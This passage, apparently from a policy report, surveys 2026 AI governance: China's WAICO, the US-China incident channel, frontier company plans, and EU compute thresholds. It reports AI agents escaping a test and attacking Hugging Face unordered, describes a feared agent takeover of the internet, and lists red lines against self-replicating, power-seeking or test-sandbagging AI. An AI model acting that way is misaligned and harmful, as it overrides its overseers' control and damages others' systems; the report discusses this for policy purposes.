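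This also makes it harder for Britain to act as an honest broker. The institute helps Britain stay in touch with both the United States and China, but Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that it is "treading a delicate path". It tests models jointly with the Americans, so Beijing might reasonably doubt its neutrality.

Britain could try both routes at once. All G20 members might accept a short text on incident reporting and human control, which Xi Jinping also called for in November. Willing countries could then add independent checks with real access to models. But leaders might celebrate the weaker text and lose interest in the independent checks.

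Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called in September for a new multinational treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Unlike a G20 compact, a treaty would bind the countries that ratified it. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded to his call by praising the AI Security Institute's funding and its collaboration with industry.

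### A deal before a law

Critics also point out that Britain is asking other countries to accept principles that it does not require at home. It has no law on how companies develop frontier models. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, its policy since 2022 has mostly been to let existing regulators deal with AI where people use it. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to fill the gap but has not introduced a bill.

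In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with stronger independent oversight and duties that depend on how risky a system is. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, Business Quarter reported. After the Hugging Face attack, another committee asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter published by the UK Parliament.

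Burnham told the Liaison Committee that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He conceded that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which lets the government add some requirements later, does not fully address the challenges of AI. The government has set no timetable for a separate AI bill.

His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the best argument for this order in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan said that no country can be "an isolated island" because developers openly release increasingly capable models. A British law could not stop someone abroad from releasing a dangerous model that people in Britain could download. Strict rules in one medium-sized market might also lead companies to release their models there late or not at all. But Narayan promised that "we will legislate wherever necessary".

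The argument is weaker for rules that Britain could enforce alone. Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to let the AI Security Institute test it first, and to report serious incidents to the institute. The European Union passed its AI Act without waiting for a global agreement. A British law could also make the Compact more persuasive, since other governments could see how the guardrails work in practice. A G20 compact would not bind companies, so Britain would eventually need a law if it wanted to make the guardrails compulsory.

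In the same speech, Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833 with just four inspectors. Narayan said earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison also supports the critics, because the inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter a mill, while the AI Security Institute has expertise but no right to enter a laboratory. If Burnham waits for the Manchester summit and a bill then takes a year to pass, the institute would not gain that right until late 2028, two years after its directors wrote their letter.

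## What does China propose, and what have China and the United States agreed on?

China wants countries to write AI standards mainly through the UN, developers to share their models openly, and poorer countries to get more of AI's benefits. In July 2026 it founded an international AI organisation in Shanghai, which has dozens of members but no known powers over developers. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They have not publicly said what counts as an incident or who will answer a call.

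### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 action plan

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It asks governments to sort AI systems by risk and test them accordingly, and developers to keep AI under human control. It also opposes blocs that keep other countries from developing AI, an allusion to American limits on chip exports. In it, China supported discussing an international institution for AI within the UN. Nearly three years later, more than 20 leaders asked UN members to explore a similar idea, but China did not join them.

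China then concentrated on helping other countries use AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The figure comes from a 2026 commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* ("Global AI governance depends on action").

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, according to Geopolitechs (2025). He was speaking at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and political meeting in the city. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

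China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Most of its 13 points are about innovation, infrastructure, data and access. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats and emergency plans. These overlap with what Western governments have proposed, but the plan has no thresholds or deadlines and names no one to do the testing.

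### What Xi and the conference chair wanted in 2026

Xi gave the conference's keynote speech in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English version, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also wanted governments to keep improving their measures against "loss of control".

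Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of a loss-of-control risk specific to AI. She cautioned that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Chinese officials might therefore consider a chatbot uncontrolled if it criticised the Communist Party, even if its developer could correct it or switch it off at any time. Britain's prime minister also wants people to be able to control AI, but he and Xi may mean different things by "control".

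Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, linked Xi's interest in safety to the progress of Chinese companies. When their models were far behind, officials treated the dangers of the most capable models as remote. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, China needs to address those dangers if it wants to lead. Lu left open whether the change was more than opportunism.

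The conference's closing text, published in English by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *Chair’s Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), deals more directly with frontier models. The chair said leading AI companies should proceed "with prudence", build guardrails into large language models and deploy frontier models safely. The chair also wanted clear limits on what AI agents may decide, a way for people to trace what agents did, and worldwide arrangements for managing AI crises.

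As host in Shanghai, China could write the chair's statement without the agreement of the other countries present. The statement leaves out independent testing and deadlines for reporting incidents. When G20 ministers met six weeks later, they did not mention frontier models.

### UN standards, open models and access

China accepted the G20 ministers' text at Chapel Hill in September 2026. But at the meeting, its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, argued for a different approach, with the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's Chinese news report *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

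Moving more of this work to the UN would give governments more say over it, because they are the voting members of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. ISO and IEC, which also write AI standards, are outside the UN. Their members are national standards bodies, which often rely on experts from companies. China would gain from the change, since it has many allies among the governments of developing countries. The UN route would also include countries that have no companies able to send engineers to standards meetings.

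Jiang also described open source as an effective way to narrow the digital divide. A university in Tanzania, for example, could download a Chinese model and adapt it to Swahili without paying for each use, and nobody abroad could switch the model off. This offer is attractive after the American government's order in June led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

But Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China noted in the DigiChina forum that the risk of releasing open models grows as they become more powerful. Frontier models are also expensive to train, so Chinese companies have a growing reason to charge for access. Schaefer concluded that Xi was not yet ready to abandon open source, but expected Beijing to require more testing before release and to set stricter limits on what companies can publish. If that happens, China could adopt pre-release testing at home before it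 accepts any international rule on it.

Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised to share an AI weather-warning system with 30 countries and to set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. These commitments are specific enough to check, but the training programme is small. Shared equally among the more than 130 developing states in the Group of 77, it would give each fewer than eight places a year.

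### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. DW also listed Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela.

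Eight more countries signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and the published names include no G7 country. Kazakhstan signed both the agreement and the September call for a new international institution, so governments do not have to choose between them.

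WAICO is based in Shanghai and is independent of the UN, though its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. China became the first member to ratify the agreement in November 2026. Economic Daily reported that China's planning agency was still working to get the organisation running that month.

The official summaries of the agreement do not mention any power to write binding rules, test models, inspect developers or punish anyone. A Chinese research institute has given a fuller account of WAICO's functions, summarised in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*:

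- WAICO would coordinate rules on how to classify the risks of large models and how transparent algorithms should be.
- It would run a fund for AI training and computing infrastructure in developing countries.
- It would help members detect deepfakes and respond to AI attacks that cross borders.

This is the institute's interpretation rather than the treaty text, so WAICO may end up doing less.

Safety is part of WAICO's purpose but is unlikely to be its main work. The founding agreement is meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Chinese text of the chair's statement (CCTV News, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明*, 2026) describes the aim as helping countries in the global South develop AI faster and become better at inventing, using and governing it. Help with governing could include some safety work, such as teaching a health ministry to test a chatbot before hospitals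 use it.

WAICO could do much less about the most capable models. China is probably the only member with developers near the frontier, and Beijing can already regulate them without an international organisation. WAICO would help if China let other members see test results for Chinese models or send their own evaluators, but the official summaries include no commitment to do either.

### Support for WAICO and doubts about it

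UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He argued that a few countries or companies should not govern AI by themselves. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading international institution.

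The case for WAICO is strongest on representation. It is open to every state, including the many that had joined none of the earlier initiatives, and its members can help build the organisation instead of joining one that richer countries designed. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, expected China's offers to carry more weight in countries without frontier laboratories, which make up most of the world.

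Schaefer saw WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. The United States has a similar commercial aim in its AI Exports Program, but a country whose schools and ministries all run on Chinese models might still hesitate to report a flaw in them. Schaefer also pointed out that China's earlier attempts at creating technology governance bodies had not been especially successful, and wanted a broader range of countries to sign. None of the eight countries that joined at the end of July is a G20 member.

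Costigan doubted that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political interests. Taiwan, for example, is developing a language model based on its own government data, traditional Chinese characters and indigenous languages. Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, although Xi had said AI should not erode the uniqueness of different cultures.

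WAICO is also hard to reconcile with China's own principles. The conference chair complained that AI governance was fragmented and wanted the UN to play the central role, but China then added another organisation outside the UN. If WAICO and the international network of AI institutes wrote different tests for the same danger, a developer could pass one and fail the other.

### The US-China incident channel

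American and Chinese economic officials met in New York in September 2026 and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Trump then hosted Xi in Washington from 23 to 25 September.

After the visit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence") and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's version was almost identical but used the term "AI". The channel is presumably meant for all AI incidents, not only those involving machines smarter than people.

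The two governments gave the channel about a sentence each. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the Chinese account of the summit "light on details". The published wording leaves at least four questions open:

- **What is an incident?** It could mean only an attack by escaped AI agents, or also the theft of a model, a terrorist's use of one, or a worrying test result.
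- **Who answers?** Neither government named an office. Economic officials helped prepare the agreement, but a cyberattack at three in the morning needs security staff who are on duty.
- **How quickly must they respond?** The governments did not announce a deadline or a duty to reply.
- **What happens to the information?** A warning about a flaw in a model could help the other side fix its own systems, or exploit the flaw.

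Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Chinese investigators would see a skilled attack from American servers and might suspect US intelligence. The American side could call promptly to explain that the attack was an accident and tell the bank which connections to block. Such a call could be very valuable even if the two countries agreed on nothing else about AI.

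As of early December, there is no public sign that either government has used the channel or that the planned November dialogue settled how the channel will work. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Regular test calls would help create that habit and show whether the other side answers.

The two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An accident involving an AI-controlled military drone could fall under either arrangement, so officials would need to decide in advance which line to use.

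### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, affirmed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had stated such a limit together.

The 2024 statement sets a rule that an AI system must not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The rule is narrow enough for both sides to understand, but the statement includes no way to carry it out. The 2026 agreement creates a way to communicate but sets no rule, and the term "AI incident" could cover almost anything.

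Neither country can verify that the other is following the nuclear rule, because that would mean inspecting some of its most secret computer systems. The rule also allows AI to influence a human decision. If an AI system wrongly warned of incoming missiles and gave a president six minutes to respond, the president would formally remain in control but might have little chance to notice the mistake.

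The Lima statement was easy to accept because neither military wanted to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Limits on frontier models would be harder to agree on, since they could slow down the companies each government wants to succeed. The statement shows that the two countries can agree on a specific danger, but it is weak evidence that they would accept broader limits.

### The APEC meeting in Shenzhen

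Trump and Xi met again in November 2026, when China hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. APEC's 21 members, which include Russia, Japan and Australia, make decisions by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding.

APEC leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 at their previous meeting, in Gyeongju, South Korea. It deals mainly with innovation, skills and investment in infrastructure, and does not set safety requirements for frontier models. Xi also promoted WAICO at the Gyeongju meeting.

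Xi and Trump made no progress toward a common safety standard in their Shenzhen speeches. Two months after agreeing on the incident channel, the two leaders still disagreed about whether countries should have common rules.

### Can a hotline work without common standards?

The history of crisis hotlines suggests that countries can exchange simple messages without many shared rules. The United States and the Soviet Union had few shared rules on nuclear weapons when they set up their hotline in 1963, after slow communications had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline began as a teleprinter link.

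The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. The Soviets could understand this message without sharing American views on the war, and their forces nearby could watch what the aircraft did.

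In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Officials therefore knew in advance which incidents to report. An AI agreement could likewise require notification for a short list of incidents, such as AI agents attacking foreign networks without permission or thieves copying the weights of a frontier model. Such a list would be much easier to negotiate than a full safety standard.

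A hotline also fails if one side will not use it. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Better definitions would not have helped in either case. Chinese officials may need approval from above before they can speak, and refusing a call is also a way to show anger.

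Cyberattacks are a closer comparison to AI incidents, because the source is often unclear. In October 2016 the United States used a channel set up for such incidents to warn Russia about interference in the US presidential election. Russia received the message but continued to deny responsibility, and the channel had no means of establishing who was right. The same could happen if Washington blamed a Chinese model for an attack and Beijing insisted that criminals had downloaded and altered it.

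An AI hotline would also depend on private companies, which run most frontier models and usually learn of an accident first. The nuclear hotline didn't have this problem because the American and Soviet governments owned their weapons. Unless American and Chinese companies have to tell their governments about accidents quickly, the officials on the line may not know about one until the other side calls.

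## What have AI companies, their staff and campaigners proposed?

The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI want outsiders to test the most capable AI models before release. They disagree about whether a government agency, an industry body or an international forum should decide what happens when a model does badly in those tests. In September 2026 the three companies were planning their own standards body, without government oversight. Company employees and campaigners have made broader requests, most of which governments have not taken up.

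### The chief executives' plans

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI published their plans within about five weeks in June and July 2026. Each modelled his plan on an existing regulator.

Amodei's model for AI oversight is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether new aircraft may fly in the United States. Anthropic had previously mostly supported laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures, because Amodei feared that stricter rules written too early would miss the real dangers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that the dangers had arrived. He wants mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block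 a release only because of these risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis prefers a standards body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the US federal government. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

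In the Financial Times, Altman proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. This US-led forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards.

The table also includes a plan that Amodei published in November.

| Plan | Who tests | Who can block a model | What should be international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | A government agency, or private testers the government authorises | The US government, from the start | Compatible standards within a coalition of democracies |
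| Hassabis, July | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, models that failed could not enter the US market | Shared standards that build on the American ones |
| Altman, mid-2026 | Independent testers | The forum, by limiting access to frontier models and markets | The certifying body itself |
| Amodei, November | Outside testers, and evaluators embedded in each company | The government, which could also stop risky training | Safety coordination with China, alongside export controls |

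Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals could lead to similar rules, but the order of the steps matters. During Hassabis's voluntary stage, a company could still release a model that had done badly on the tests. His reason for waiting is sensible, since an unreliable test with legal force could block harmless models and pass dangerous ones. But several generations of models could come out before the tests became compulsory.

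Amodei and Hassabis also propose different ways to choose which models to test. Amodei would use a threshold for the computing power used in training. Developers can check this before training starts, but it could miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power. Hassabis would use scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, which would catch such a model, but only after somebody had built and tested it.

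None of the three proposals has an easy way to include China. Members of Amodei's coalition would share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, so Beijing would probably see the coalition as an attempt to contain China, even though Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. Altman's forum would have leverage over countries that need American models or customers, but less over China, which has strong models of its own.

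### What Amodei added in the autumn

The June and July plans focus on the period before a model is released, but one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave that attack as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

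He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting "employee-like access". The evaluators would report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and check whether it kept its safety promises. This has a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

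On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Over four such models, the waits would total eight months to a year. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on safety work.

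Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training.

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the Anthropic CEO's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But the White House could still resist a bill, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

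### The companies' own standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

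Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokers and is funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and licenses people who sell securities (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

FINRA has much more power over its members than an ordinary trade association. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel those that break its rules. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers misleading information, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. The SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and a firm that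 FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes an authority that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. The authority would also certify outside auditors, much as FINRA licenses brokers.

The proposal lacks the features that give FINRA its power. No law would require an AI developer to join, so one that disliked a test result could presumably leave. No agency would review the authority's rules, and the companies have not said how the authority would enforce them.

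The companies originally wanted federal oversight. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Report: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up AI safety organisation, launching as early as this year"), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of what happened next. White House staff drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

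In September the working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the US government's testing centre, which some members thought had too few resources. The group was considering several well-known people for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not approached all of them. The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. As of early December, there is no public sign that they have done so.

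At the end of September, a wider group of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the participants, and reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Meta and Nvidia were therefore willing to accept voluntary audits, even though their leaders had opposed a new regulator.

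### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later the number had passed 1,200, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Company leaders signed as well as staff, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

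The signatories asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were most concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, or say what the tools should be, who should build them or when they should be ready. One such tool might confirm that a rival's data centres are not training a forbidden model. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want a neutral party to check that everyone slows down together.

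The letter has had more influence on the companies than on Washington. Amodei borrowed its title for his September essay, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported his call for a slowdown. The Trump administration's new incident channel with China could alert either country to an accident, but it would not help anyone slow development or check that others had done so.

### Red lines and The Elders

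In September 2025, campaigners outside the companies asked for firmer limits in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel Prize winners and two former heads of state. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and to have "robust enforcement mechanisms" working by then. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

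The signatories did not list any red lines. That probably helped so many people to agree, but it left governments with the hardest task, choosing the red lines. Many of the signatories, including senior Chinese scientists, had signed an earlier statement that did list some. It called for bans on AI that copies itself without permission, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks on its own or deliberately does badly on tests.

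OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face cyberattack without anyone ordering it, so they arguably crossed one of those lines. Governments writing such a ban would need to decide whether an accident counts as a violation, and whether the developer should pay a fine, delete the model or stop its research.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on a set of red lines or a way to enforce them. In September, Amodei asked the Security Council for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, which would qualify as a red line. Transformer had predicted in 2025 that American opposition would make concrete action unlikely.

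On 27 March 2026, The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, made a broader appeal in *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). Five members of the group and 11 others, mostly academics, signed it. They rejected the idea that companies will regulate themselves and called on governments to act urgently in three areas: peace and security, human rights and the rule of law, and the environment.

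They also wanted "AI safety" to cover social, political and economic harms. This broader definition could attract countries that worry more about surveillance or scarce water than about AI agents escaping human control. But it could make a common standard harder to write, because governments that agree about biological weapons may disagree about surveillance.

The Elders' declaration called for a more inclusive global dialogue and an "essential role" for the UN, but did not propose a particular treaty, test or deadline. The UN's Global Dialogue first met in July, but governments had approved it before The Elders published the declaration. Two signatories, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, now lead the UN's scientific panel.

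### Would the rules favour the largest companies?

Critics call the companies' plans regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them.

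In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A slowdown could protect its lead, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

Hassabis has partly answered the charge. The tests he proposes would apply only to frontier models, so most start-ups and universities would be exempt, and the standards body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. But a start-up that caught up with the leading companies would lose its exemption and have to pass tests that its rivals had helped to design.

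Hassabis wants companies to work with the standards body to fix serious flaws found after release, but developers of open models could not fix copies that people had already downloaded. According to 李, the companies do not expect their authority's first round to cover Meta or many open-model developers. That would spare those developers the cost of testing, but it could also leave them out when the first standards are written.

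### Could cooperation break competition law?

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then get less for their money.

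The leaders replied differently to this kind of objection. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. Companies that agree on how to test whether their models help with biological weapons can still compete on everything else, but an agreement to release better models more slowly looks much more like the conduct that antitrust law forbids.

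Government supervision would also help protect a standards body from antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange had not broken antitrust law by fixing brokers' commissions, because the SEC had the power to review them. A standards body without government oversight probably could not rely on that defence.

### Should companies set their own tests?

A company that helps write a test can choose one that its models will pass. It can also train a model to do well on the known questions without making it safer. Hassabis accepts that developers would help design the first tests, because they know the models best, but he wants the standards body to learn to write secret tests of its own.

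Stanton reported that Amodei has warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, although Anthropic is helping to plan a body that would amount roughly to self-regulation. Amodei could defend the body as a stopgap until Congress passes a law, but lawmakers might then see less need for one.

Letting the government run the tests also has risks. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. A president could use that regulator to punish a company that criticised him, or to let a friendly company release a model that had failed the tests.

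Even an established public regulator can come to rely on the companies it oversees. The FAA, the model for Amodei's proposal, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei would let private organisations test AI models with the government's authorisation. These organisations could also come to depend on developers if developers chose and paid their own testers.

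## What would minimum safety and security standards contain?

A minimum standard for frontier models needs at least five parts: a rule for which models it covers, tests before release, access for external evaluators, deadlines for reporting incidents, and protection for model weights. Most of the 2026 proposals name some of these parts but leave out the details. The fullest template is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has specific requirements for nearly all of these parts.

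### The European template

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought in 2025 that the safety and security chapter might indicate which practices would shape expectations worldwide.

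The biggest change since then is that the Commission can now enforce the Act against these developers. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no enforcement powers until a year later. According to Yicai, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix problems and have a model taken off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

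Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act, such as rules for certain high-risk AI systems, but went ahead with enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

The Commission may not have enough people to use its powers well. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has more experts but no legal power to demand a model.

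### Which models would a standard cover?

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs the strictest treatment, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵ operations. One with a trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens would need about 2 × 10²⁶.

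| Training compute | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Covered, at three times the threshold | Not covered, at 30% of the threshold |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered, at 20 times the threshold | Covered, at twice the threshold |

Leaving out the smaller model may not be safe, even though the larger one used nearly seven times as much computing power. Recent evidence suggests that many of the most capable models also fall below California's line. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he credits fast progress in algorithms, which lets developers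 get more capability from the same amount of computing.

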